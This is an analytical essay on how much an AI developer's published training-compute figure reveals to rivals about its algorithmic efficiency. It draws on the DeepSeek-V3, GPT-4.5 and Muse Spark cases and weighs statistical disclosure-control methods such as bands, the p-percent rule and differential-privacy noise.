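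That comparison has already affected xAI's reputation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but that the model was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacks algorithmic improvements that its rivals have. They had no official compute figure and relied on what they knew about the size of xAI's training effort.

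Outsiders know more about developers' total computing capacity than about individual training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It had earlier estimated, tentatively, that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI puts worldwide capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so OpenAI's share would be about 1.7 to 2.6 million. This total limits how large a single training run could be, but it doesn't show how large any run was, because OpenAI also uses the chips to serve customers, run experiments and train other models at the same time.

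Estimates based on Anthropic's finances run into the same difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, $10 billion would buy about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A training run that took 5% of that would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and one that took 30% would have used about 2 × 10^27. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, which would raise both figures.

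Outsiders don't know what share of a developer's compute spending goes into a final training run. Epoch AI has tried to measure this share for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose accounts are partly public. It compares about a year of compute spending with the training compute of models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. The result could help with estimates for other companies, but a laboratory with a hundred times the budget and many more users may divide its spending differently.

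Rivals would therefore learn much more from an official compute figure for these models than they would have for GPT-4.5. They could replace a range spanning a factor of six or more with a single number. They couldn't have narrowed that range using benchmark scores without assuming the developer's efficiency.

### Publishing the ratio and withholding the total

Laboratories sometimes disclose the multiplier but keep the compute secret. The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model, described GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". The same sentence began by saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted the line about the frontier within hours, for unclear reasons. The later version also omitted the efficiency claim. OpenAI may have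 regretted giving the number, or it may equally have deleted the whole sentence to remove an embarrassing description of its new product.

Outsiders can also work backwards from a published efficiency multiplier to estimate a model's training compute. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 higher than the original GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' index. At a slope of 0.168, GPT-4's recipe would have needed about 18 times its original compute to reach that level. Epoch AI estimates the original compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5's effective compute, with GPT-4 as the baseline, is about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing by OpenAI's multiplier of at least 10 gives actual compute of at most 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

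This is well below the chip-based range of 1.1 to 5.0 × 10^26. From that range, an outsider would conclude that GPT-4.5's recipe was between 0.8 and 3.6 times as efficient as GPT-4's, whereas OpenAI claimed more than 10. The two are barely compatible if the true slope is 0.12 and the training run was at the low end of the range. OpenAI may also have measured efficiency by loss, which could show a larger gain than benchmarks do. It didn't define "computational efficiency", so the figure might not refer to training. Without a stated method, the ratio is hard to check, and rivals can't safely calculate much from it.

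Inflection has provided a little evidence about GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has kept secret. It stated that Inflection-2.5, the successor to its Inflection-2 model, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, though how it knew the figure is unclear. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 10^25 that Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI found this implausible and listed 10^25 for both Inflection models. If Inflection-2.5 did take at least 10^25 FLOP and the 40% is accurate, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

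Meta was more careful in April 2026, when it announced that Muse Spark's recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick's to reach the same capability. It specified that the comparison concerned pre-training and came from small models trained with the new recipe, which is closer to a proper measurement than anything outsiders can do. But Meta didn't disclose Muse Spark's total compute, and its reinforcement learning graphs give compute in training steps without stating the FLOP per step.

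Outsiders can calculate Maverick's compute from the details Meta released, so they know roughly how much the new recipe would need to match it. They don't know how much more than that Meta used to train Muse Spark. Dividing Muse Spark's effective compute by 10 would be unreliable, because its benchmark scores include the benefits of reasoning and Meta's ratio doesn't. The ratio may also be different at full scale if the two recipes' lines aren't parallel.

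Meta added that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. To make this comparison, Meta must have known or estimated how much compute those models took to train. Developers that publish their training details therefore give more secretive competitors a baseline they can use to advertise their own efficiency.

Both large companies compared their new models with their own earlier ones, which makes the numbers look more impressive than they are. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two years after GPT-4, so its tenfold gain works out to a little over threefold a year, an ordinary rate by most published estimates. Meta's tenfold gain took about a year, which matches Ho's best guess for the whole field, although his figure includes gains from post-training. Llama 4 was also an easy model to beat. Epoch AI noted that even Behemoth, the largest of that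 generation, hadn't clearly outperformed other companies' best models.

News reports, including one in Fortune (2026), nonetheless repeated Meta's figure. Meta was trying to convince investors and potential employees that it had recovered from a disappointing model, so the benefit of the publicity probably outweighed any help the figure gave rivals. A developer whose efficiency had barely improved would have no such reason to publish, so the ratios that companies choose to announce probably overstate how fast the industry as a whole is improving.

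## What a rival can do with the estimate

Like Meta's announcement of a tenfold gain, an efficiency estimate from reported compute shows how large an advantage is but not how to get it. A rival can use the estimate to decide where to put its money, researchers and chips, but not to train a better model.

### Deciding whether to search

A laboratory looking for better algorithms doesn't know in advance whether any exist. Once a competitor has clearly made a large gain, most of that doubt goes away. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists this among the ways a company behind the frontier can catch up cheaply. The company may simply learn that something is possible and focus its efforts there.

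The size of the gain also suggests how much a rival could justify spending to find a better recipe. Lab A needed a quarter as much compute as the best public model at its level. With an equally good recipe, a rival about to spend $500 million on a training run could get what would otherwise cost $2 billion. A one-in-five chance of finding that recipe would be worth up to $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion difference. Companies don't publish how they set research budgets, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a rival would decide differently if the multiplier were 1.2 instead of 4.

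The rival also has a deadline, because public methods keep improving. If they improve sixfold a year, they will close a fourfold lead in about nine months, and if they improve threefold, in about 15 months. After that, the rival could have got the same gain by waiting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years.

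### Judging who is ahead

A company knows its own efficiency, so it needs only a competitor's compute and test scores to see which of them is ahead. Amodei concluded from such a comparison that DeepSeek was on trend at best. He assumed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He judged DeepSeek-V3 worse by about another factor of 2, so a developer making ordinary progress would have spent about an eighth of what Anthropic had.

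Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so DeepSeek was on trend if Sonnet cost that much and behind the trend if Sonnet cost less. Amodei put Sonnet's cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. A company that concludes DeepSeek did not beat the trend can continue its existing research instead of looking for a breakthrough that doesn't exist.

His reply in turn disclosed details about Sonnet that the software developer Simon Willison said he hadn't seen anywhere else, including its approximate cost, when Anthropic trained it, and the fact that no larger model had been involved.

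### Narrowing the search

Parameter and token counts can show where a compute saving came from, which the total alone doesn't. On 26 December 2024, when DeepSeek published its report on V3, Willison compared the model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours on about the same number of tokens. Llama also uses about 11 times as many parameters for each token, 405 billion to V3's 37 billion. Nearly all of DeepSeek's saving therefore came from using fewer parameters per token.

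A rival could conclude that it should study sparse models and how DeepSeek made one perform so well. It would still have to consider better training text and distillation as explanations, because neither shows up in a token count. If DeepSeek had published only its total training compute, training on much less text would have been an equally plausible explanation for the low figure.

Sometimes the whole secret is the choice of model size and amount of training data. Anyone who saw the parameter counts, token counts and benchmark scores for Chinchilla and Gopher could have worked out DeepMind's discovery without reading the paper.

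### Forecasting the next model

Lab A's score rose from 2.0 to 2.4 in a year. A rival that knew only the scores might expect another 0.4 and forecast 2.8 for the next model. Suppose the rival also knows that Lab A only doubled its compute that year, and that the lab's new data centre will allow a tenfold increase. If the recipe again improves by a factor of 5.4, the next model will have 54 times as much effective compute as the last one. At a slope of 0.168, that adds 0.67 to the score, for a forecast of about 3.1. The difference between the two forecasts equals roughly six months of progress at the frontier.

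This forecast is much less sensitive to the slope than the efficiency multiplier is. With a slope of 0.12 or 0.20, the forecast stays between 2.99 and 3.12. The rival uses the slope to convert scores into compute and then compute back into scores, so most of the error cancels. The forecast's main weakness is its assumption that Lab A's recipe will keep improving at the same rate. No developer has described forecasting a competitor this way, so this use is inferred from the formulas, though any laboratory could easily make the same inference.

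### Estimating what another state can do with its chips

Governments have a similar question about other countries. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. Through the access effect, more actors can afford a given capability as it gets cheaper. Through the performance effect, everyone, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others follow without necessarily closing the gap.

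The access effect gives a simple estimate of the delay. Suppose a leading developer needed 10^26 FLOP to reach some capability, and another state's largest possible run is 10^25. That state has to wait until its recipes are ten times as efficient as the leader's was. The wait depends on how fast efficiency improves and on how good the state's recipes already are:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait if its recipe equals the leader's | Wait if its recipe is a quarter as efficient |
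|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 1.6 years |

An analyst with no efficiency estimate wouldn't know which column to use. The table also assumes that the state never gets more chips. Pilz and colleagues make similar simplifications and point out where they fail. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, and both lengthen the wait. If a developer releases a model's weights, the wait drops to zero.

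DeepSeek shows how much the multiplier can matter. *DeepSeek*, Allen's 2025 written testimony to the US House of Representatives, relays an industry estimate that the company and its parent had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the H20 has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100, so together the chips equal about 24,500 H100s. At the 34% utilisation of V3's training, they could do about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. This is an upper limit, because the chips were in several places and the parent company also used them for trading.

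DeepSeek matched Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with about an eleventh of the compute. At that efficiency, its chips could match a training run of roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP under Meta's recipe. An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek's recipe was no better than Llama 3.1's would expect those chips to produce a model only somewhat better than Llama 3.1 405B.

A government should be careful with a figure that the other side reports about itself. Allen notes that DeepSeek could not have admitted to training on H100s without confessing to a breach of US export controls. He still finds DeepSeek's account plausible, because many of V3's design choices suit chips with slow connections, such as the H800. Amodei adds that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

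### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The reaction to DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of people drawing conclusions from a training figure, and many of them misread the figure. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The total covers every stage from pre-training to post-training. It does not include salaries, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total also excludes earlier research and experiments.

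These omissions don't affect an estimate of V3's efficiency under the usual count, but they make it very misleading to compare $5.6 million with another company's entire budget, as much of the public did.

Share prices fell a month after the figure became public. DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). Investors apparently reasoned that if good models needed so little compute, the industry would buy fewer chips. Amodei called the fall baffling, because developers usually use efficiency gains to train better models.

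The fall is poor evidence of the effect a compute figure can have by itself. Allen attributes much of the attention to the fact that R1 showed users its reasoning and came from China. Epoch AI also complained that public discussion often confused V3's pre-training with the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

Meta reportedly responded to DeepSeek by setting up four "war rooms" of engineers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*). The Decoder reported that two of them studied how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, a third looked into its training data, and the fourth considered how to restructure Meta's own models. DeepSeek had published its methods, so Meta's engineers had more than the estimate to work from. But DeepSeek had disclosed little about its data, so they had to work backwards from the result to learn about that.

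Llama 4, which Meta released a little over two months later to a disappointing reception, showed little obvious benefit. Meta may have finished much of the training before it had the competitor's recipe. Still, knowing that the competitor was more efficient, and even having the recipe, didn't guarantee a quick recovery.

American officials questioned the source of the efficiency. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, Fortune (2025) reported. Neither he nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence of theft, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). The GPU-hours couldn't confirm or rule out the claim, but if it was true, part of V3's apparent efficiency came from compute that OpenAI had paid for.

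Policy analysts drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's low cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less. The RAND commentary argued for tighter controls. It countered that leading American companies also work constantly on efficiency, that scarce compute limits experiments, and that small start-ups would lead the field if scarcity improved efficiency so much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) took the middle position that controls can slow a country's progress but not stop it, because algorithms can improve even when the supply of chips doesn't.

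### What later analysis corrected

Within days, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared the $6 million headline to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product, in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, and put total server spending for DeepSeek and its parent at about $1.6 billion. Some corrections went slightly too far. Allen told Congress that the $5.576 million left out post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes $10,000 for it.

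*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used ordinary scaling formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design should need 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concluded that V3's architecture follows the known scaling laws. This makes the reported hours plausible for a model of that size, but the estimate doesn't test how good the model is, so it can't confirm the efficiency multiplier.

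Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately left R1's compute out of its January paper because the figure would show that it had more chips than it had implied. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, which is about 12 days on those chips and 5% of the GPU-hours V3 took. Such a small figure fits Amodei's guess that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed, but it doesn't fit the suspicion of Patel and colleagues well unless it leaves out much of the experimentation and synthetic data.

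The distillation claim is still unresolved but matters less than it did. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researcher Tunstall says he can't completely rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs, but other laboratories' replication attempts suggest that DeepSeek's training method works without them.

### Why the leak may be small

The simplest argument for publishing compute is that the figure doesn't reveal how the developer achieved its efficiency. Allen compares AI to computer chips. For decades, people could predict that chip performance would double about every two years, but not which company or invention would make it happen. In AI too, he writes, the size of an improvement is easier to forecast than its source. If so, a developer that reports an ordinary gain tells its rivals little they couldn't have predicted from the trend.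 Both Allen and Amodei thought V3 was roughly in line with that trend.

A rival that sees an unusual gain still has to find the cause, and there may be more than one. Wendy Chang, a policy analyst quoted in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, says many of DeepSeek's techniques weren't new, and that the achievement was combining them successfully. Multi-head latent attention, which was new, reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. According to Patel and colleagues, developing it took a team several months and a lot of GPU time.

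Company accounts suggest how expensive this kind of exploration is. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and over roughly the following year, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to exploration. A rival that obtains a working method can skip much of this work, but one that has only an efficiency multiplier still has to do nearly all of it, though it can skip deciding whether to begin.

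Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when its Hailuo video models are excluded. The three companies are therefore weak evidence about how much followers save.

Ideas also spread in faster ways. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had built new ideas on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy anything DeepSeek published almost immediately. In early March 2025, less than seven weeks after R1's release, Allen reported that researchers at American universities had reproduced some of the results and that American companies were adapting the techniques.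 He adds that some of these companies had already discovered a few of the techniques and kept them secret.

Even unpublished work leaks. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even weak adversaries could feasibly get secrets through people, including employees who talk too freely. None of these writers says that publishing compute is therefore harmless, but a competitor that can hire a laboratory's engineers or train on its model's answers has better sources of information than a total in FLOP.

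### Why a small hint may be enough

The opposing argument is that many of the best ideas are short and easy to test, so a rival can rediscover them once it knows there is something to find. This is an inference that combines points from two sources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some of the most valuable insights are compact, but their concern is theft and leaks. Denain and Wu write that knowing something is possible can help a follower, but they don't discuss compute reporting.

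*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much compute rediscovery takes. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no training compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they worked on real hardware. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

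These totals understate the compute needed for discovery. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing to show that an idea still helps in a large model. These omissions probably explain most of the contrast with Denain and Wu's figures. A successful experiment may use little compute even though a laboratory has to run a great many others to find it. A hint about where to look can reduce that number, which is why parameter and token counts are more revealing than a total compute figure.

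Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they already have enough chips for this kind of research. The RAND commentary argues that more chips allow far more experiments, giving American companies a significant edge. Barnett's own data give some support to that view for the future, since the compute required for innovations that needed a meaningful amount of it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

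Reasoning models are the closest thing to a real test. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and showed users its final answers but not its full reasoning. DeepSeek matched o1 on many tests about four months later. Patel and colleagues attribute the speed to the newness of the approach, which gave large gains for little compute. But DeepSeek had more information than a numerical estimate would give. It knew from the product that the model reasoned before answering, and that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it.

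A bare compute figure is a much weaker hint than that. It would help a rival most if the efficiency gain was far above the trend and hadn't already leaked in some other way, and if the rival could run many experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about the resources a thief needs to use a stolen recipe. So the companies best able to exploit a competitor's figure are probably a handful of laboratories of about the same size, which also have the best chance of hiring its staff.

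## How much ranges and rounding hide

A developer that wants to hide its efficiency could report a band, a range with limits fixed in advance, instead of an exact figure. Lab A, which trained its model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would report only "10^25 to 10^26 FLOP". Rivals who divide the effective compute of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP by each end of the band get a multiplier between about 5 and 47, where the exact figure gave 20.

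The figure of 20 was already very uncertain, so the band may conceal less than it seems to. Its effect depends on how much worse it makes a rival's estimate. The calculations for Lab A below apply standard formulas to the example and do not come from a published study.

### Bands on a logarithmic scale

The multiplier is a ratio, so its errors are easiest to measure in powers of ten. On this scale, Lab A's compute is 25.38, and the band runs from 25 to 26, so its width w is 1. If a rival treats every point in the band as equally likely, the standard deviation is w/√12, or 0.29 for a tenfold band.

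The rival also has an error in effective compute, s, which comes from the benchmarks and the baseline. Provided the two errors are independent, they combine as

total error = √(s² + w²/12)

A reasonable value for s is 0.3, which means a typical error of a factor of 2. The three Llama slopes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* disagree enough to produce an error of about that size for Lab A, even before counting hidden teacher models or reasoning. At that value of s, the band raises the total error only from 0.30 to 0.42, so the rival's multiplier is typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 instead of 2.

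| Error in effective compute (s) | Exact report | Threefold band | Tenfold band | Hundredfold band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

Each entry is the factor by which the estimated multiplier is typically wrong. A threefold band adds almost nothing to the error unless the rival's other errors are small, and even a hundredfold band only roughly doubles the error in the middle row.

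The 90% interval for Lab A's multiplier is 6 to 61 with an exact report and 3 to 72 with the tenfold band. Either way, a rival would conclude that Lab A is well ahead of the old Llama recipe. The band hides more when the rival uses the best public models as its baseline. An exact report then gives a multiplier of 4, while the band gives anything from about 1 to 10, so the rival can't tell whether Lab A has any advantage worth searching for.

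The formula assumes that all positions in the band are equally likely, which is nearly right. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have released about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. If the numbers thin out steadily between those two points, the middle model in the band will have used about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.2 × 10^25 under the formula's assumption. The forecast also implies that the band will contain dozens of models, which would make an anonymous entry harder to identify but doesn't help a developer named in the report.

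Ordinary rounding hides much less than a tenfold band. If Lab A rounds its figure to 2 × 10^25, rivals know the true value is between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10^25, which gives a multiplier between 19 and 31. The total error rises from 0.30 to 0.31. Rounding hides less when the first digit is larger. A reported 9 × 10^25 means a true value between 8.5 and 9.5 × 10^25, a range less than a quarter as wide on the logarithmic scale.

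### Bands compared with progress and with outside estimates

If recipes become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold band covers about two years of progress, and at ten times a year it covers one. A rival that sees only the band therefore can't tell whether Lab A's recipe is up to date or a year old, though it couldn't tell very precisely from the exact figure either. At the slower rate, a total error of 0.30 corresponds to about seven and a half months of progress, and 0.42 to about ten and a half months. At the faster rate, the same errors correspond to about three and a half months and five months.

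The band's value to a rival also depends on what the rival already knew. A rival that had estimated Lab A's compute to within a factor of three would have expected a figure between 8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The band rules out only the part below 10^25, which narrows the range from ninefold to about sevenfold. An exact report would have narrowed it to a single number.

For some real models, reporting a band would have added nothing to outside estimates. Epoch AI's chip-based range for GPT-4.5, from 1.1 to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, lies entirely between 10^26 and 10^27. Its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, almost fills the band that Anthropic would have reported. Similar comparisons are possible for other models because Epoch AI now defines its database's confidence grades by 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*.

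A reported band reveals more when the outside estimate spans one of its boundaries. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for a training run of anywhere from 3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, depending on what share of the money went to the run. Learning whether such a run was above or below 10^27 would narrow that roughly sevenfold range to about threefold if it was below, or twofold if it was above.

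### Values near an edge

The same effect is much stronger for a value just past the edge of a band. Suppose outsiders think a developer used between 4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and it then reports the band from 10^25 to 10^26. Only values from 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 fit both, so outsiders now know the figure to within about 10%, almost as precisely as an exact report would tell them.

Statistical agencies have studied this problem for decades, because they publish business data from which companies would like to work out their competitors' figures. In *Using Uncertainty Intervals to Analyze Confidentiality Rules for Magnitude Data in Tables*, Massell (2006), of the US Census Bureau, distinguishes two standards of protection. Sliding protection requires only that the range be wide enough, while two-sided protection requires enough room both above and below the true value. In a band from 10^24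 to 10^25, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would easily have sliding protection. It would fail a two-sided test with a required margin of 10%, because the top of the band is only 3% above the true value.

A rival that saw only the range wouldn't know the value was so close to the top. But if 10^25 is also a legal threshold, the rival might guess this, since developers have a reason to stop just short of a threshold.

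Letting each developer choose its own range is worse. If Lab A reported a range from a third of its true figure to three times it, rivals would see "8 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^25" and could recover the exact figure, 2.4 × 10^25, by taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Massell calls this a midpoint attack. In his example, a company combines a published range for total sales with its own sales and rough knowledge of the smaller firms to work out that its largest competitor sold between 82 and 102 units. The midpoint, 92, is the true figure. Conventional rounding and fixed bands help because the true value is usually off centre. In a similar example with a rounded total, the midpoint is 91.5 and the true figure is 96.

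### Several releases

A developer that reports a compute band for every model gives rivals more information with each report. Suppose Lab A trains four models, each with twice the compute of the one before, and advertises the doubling. The first three fall in the band from 10^25 to 10^26, and the fourth falls in the next band.

- The third model used four times as much as the first and is still below 10^26, so the first used less than 2.5 × 10^25.
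- The fourth used eight times as much as the first and is above 10^26, so the first used more than 1.25 × 10^25.

Rivals have narrowed the compute from a tenfold range to a twofold one, which puts the multiplier between 19 and 38. When the growth between models is public, a model that crosses into a new range always reveals its compute to within the growth factor of the last step. Companies publish such ratios, as Inflection did when it compared its model with GPT-4. Rivals could also assume that Lab A's compute grew at the industry's usual rate, though the result would be less reliable.

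Two reports on the same model can also reveal more together than either does alone if their bands have different edges. If one government places Lab A's training compute between 10^25 and 10^26 and another places it between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, it must be between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), British guidance for official statisticians, calls this disclosure by differencing. In its example, one table has an age group of 15 to 19 and another has 15 to 18, so together they reveal the figures for 19-year-olds. Several fields on one form, such as the EU's, can combine similarly.

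### Two models from one laboratory

Many of the errors in s cancel when a rival compares two models from the same developer. If the models are also close in capability, s could fall to 0.1, and nearly all the concealment would then have to come from the band.

Reporting compute only as a tenfold band seems at first to hide efficiency gains well. Lab A's second model scored 0.4 higher on the index, so its effective compute was about 10.8 times as high. If both models are in the same band, the second could have used anything from a tenth to ten times as much compute as the first. Lab A's recipe could have become anywhere from 1.1 to 108 times as efficient, so a rival couldn't distinguish a year of almost no progress from an enormous breakthrough.

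But hardly anyone would expect a developer to cut its compute by nine tenths. A rival that assumes only that compute didn't fall gets a range of 1.1 to 10.8 times for the improvement. If it also learns from Lab A's chip purchases or advertising that compute doubled, it can calculate the improvement of 5.4 times without the reports. (At this larger gap in capability, the Llama slopes alone still leave an error of about 0.25.) Bands hide the amount of compute, but the rate of improvement depends only on the ratio between two amounts, which outsiders may find easier to learn.

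### The p-percent rule

A government could publish a total for all developers instead of each developer's figure. This protects a company only if its competitors cannot work out its figure from the total. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, gives an example in *A new threat to economic data*. If a county has two breweries and the government publishes how many people they employ in total, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn the other's number.

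Statisticians use the p-percent rule to find totals that are unsafe in this way. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook on confidentiality, states it as follows. A total X is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

where x₁ is the largest company's figure and x₂ is the second largest. The second company is in the best position to attack, because it can subtract more from the total than any other competitor can. Its estimate of x₁ is X − x₂, which is too high by exactly the amount that the smaller companies contribute. The rule requires this error to be at least p percent of the true figure.

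Suppose Lab A used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, Lab B 2.0 × 10^25 and Lab C 0.1 × 10^25, and a regulator publishes the total of 4.5 × 10^25. Lab B can subtract its own figure to estimate Lab A's at 2.5 × 10^25, which is 4% too high. With p set at 10, as in Massell's examples, the rule would stop the regulator from publishing the total.

However, a p of 10 is too low to protect efficiency, because an error of 10% is only 0.04 on the logarithmic scale, which is negligible next to an s of 0.3. To hide about as much as a tenfold band, p would have to be close to 100, so the smaller developers together would need to have used about as much compute as the largest. Few totals for frontier developers would pass, because a handful of companies do most of the large training runs. The rule also can't make a report on one named model safe, because a total with fewer than three contributors always fails.

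When a figure fails a disclosure test, agencies usually withhold it, and often others as well. In sdcTools' example, an agency withholds production for one part of an industry but publishes the industry total, 56,600, and the figures for the other two parts, 47,600 and 8,002. Anyone can subtract to find the withheld figure, 998, so the agency has to withhold a second one. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly tables of employment and wages, these extra deletions help to remove over 60% of more than 3.6 million entries, according to Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*.

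Webb and colleagues also note that withholding can fail when someone else publishes related data. For example, if Pennsylvania released extra figures about its businesses, readers might be able to recover federal figures withheld to protect businesses in New York. AI developers face this risk more than most companies because outsiders already publish estimates of their compute.

### Random noise

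Another option is to multiply the figure by a random number before publishing it. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* describes a version that applies one random factor to all of a business's figures. This changes many published totals by at most a few percent, because the errors largely cancel out across many businesses. They can't cancel out in a report on one model, and a change of a few percent would be too small to hide the model's efficiency. To hide as much as a tenfold band, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.29 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the published figure would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.9.

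Each model needs its own secret factor. If Lab A instead multiplied the compute of both its models by the same number, a rival could divide one report by the other, which would cancel the number and give the exact ratio. From that ratio, the rival could get the rate at which Lab A's recipe was improving. A model's factor should also stay the same whenever the developer reports that model again. If it changed each time, rivals could average the reports and remove much of the noise.

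The main advantage of noise over bands is that its designers can prove how much it hides. This is the idea behind differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record. Webb and colleagues adapt it to businesses. An agency chooses a range of values around each company's true figure and adds enough noise to make any two values in that range hard to tell apart. A number μ measures the difficulty. Telling the two values apart is at least as hard as deciding which of two bell curves, with centres μ standard deviations apart, produced a single random draw.

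For example, a rival might want to know whether Lab A used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP or only half as much, which would double its multiplier to 39. A factor of 2 is 0.30 on the logarithmic scale, so with noise of 0.29, μ is about 1.04. Webb and colleagues give a formula for the best any attacker can do:

chance of a correct detection ≤ Φ(μ + Φ⁻¹(α))

Here α is the risk of a false alarm that the rival accepts, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the rival accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that Lab A used the smaller amount, it will detect the smaller amount at most 27% of the time when Lab A did use it. No analysis of the report can raise this limit, though other evidence can. If the two amounts differ tenfold, the same noise offers little protection, and the limit rises to about 97%.

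The guarantee weakens predictably as a developer releases more reports. The combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual μ values, so four reports on the same model, each with fresh noise, double μ and raise the 27% to 67%. A developer can therefore decide in advance how much to reveal over several years. Bands don't allow this planning, because a single crossing from one band to another can reveal a great deal.

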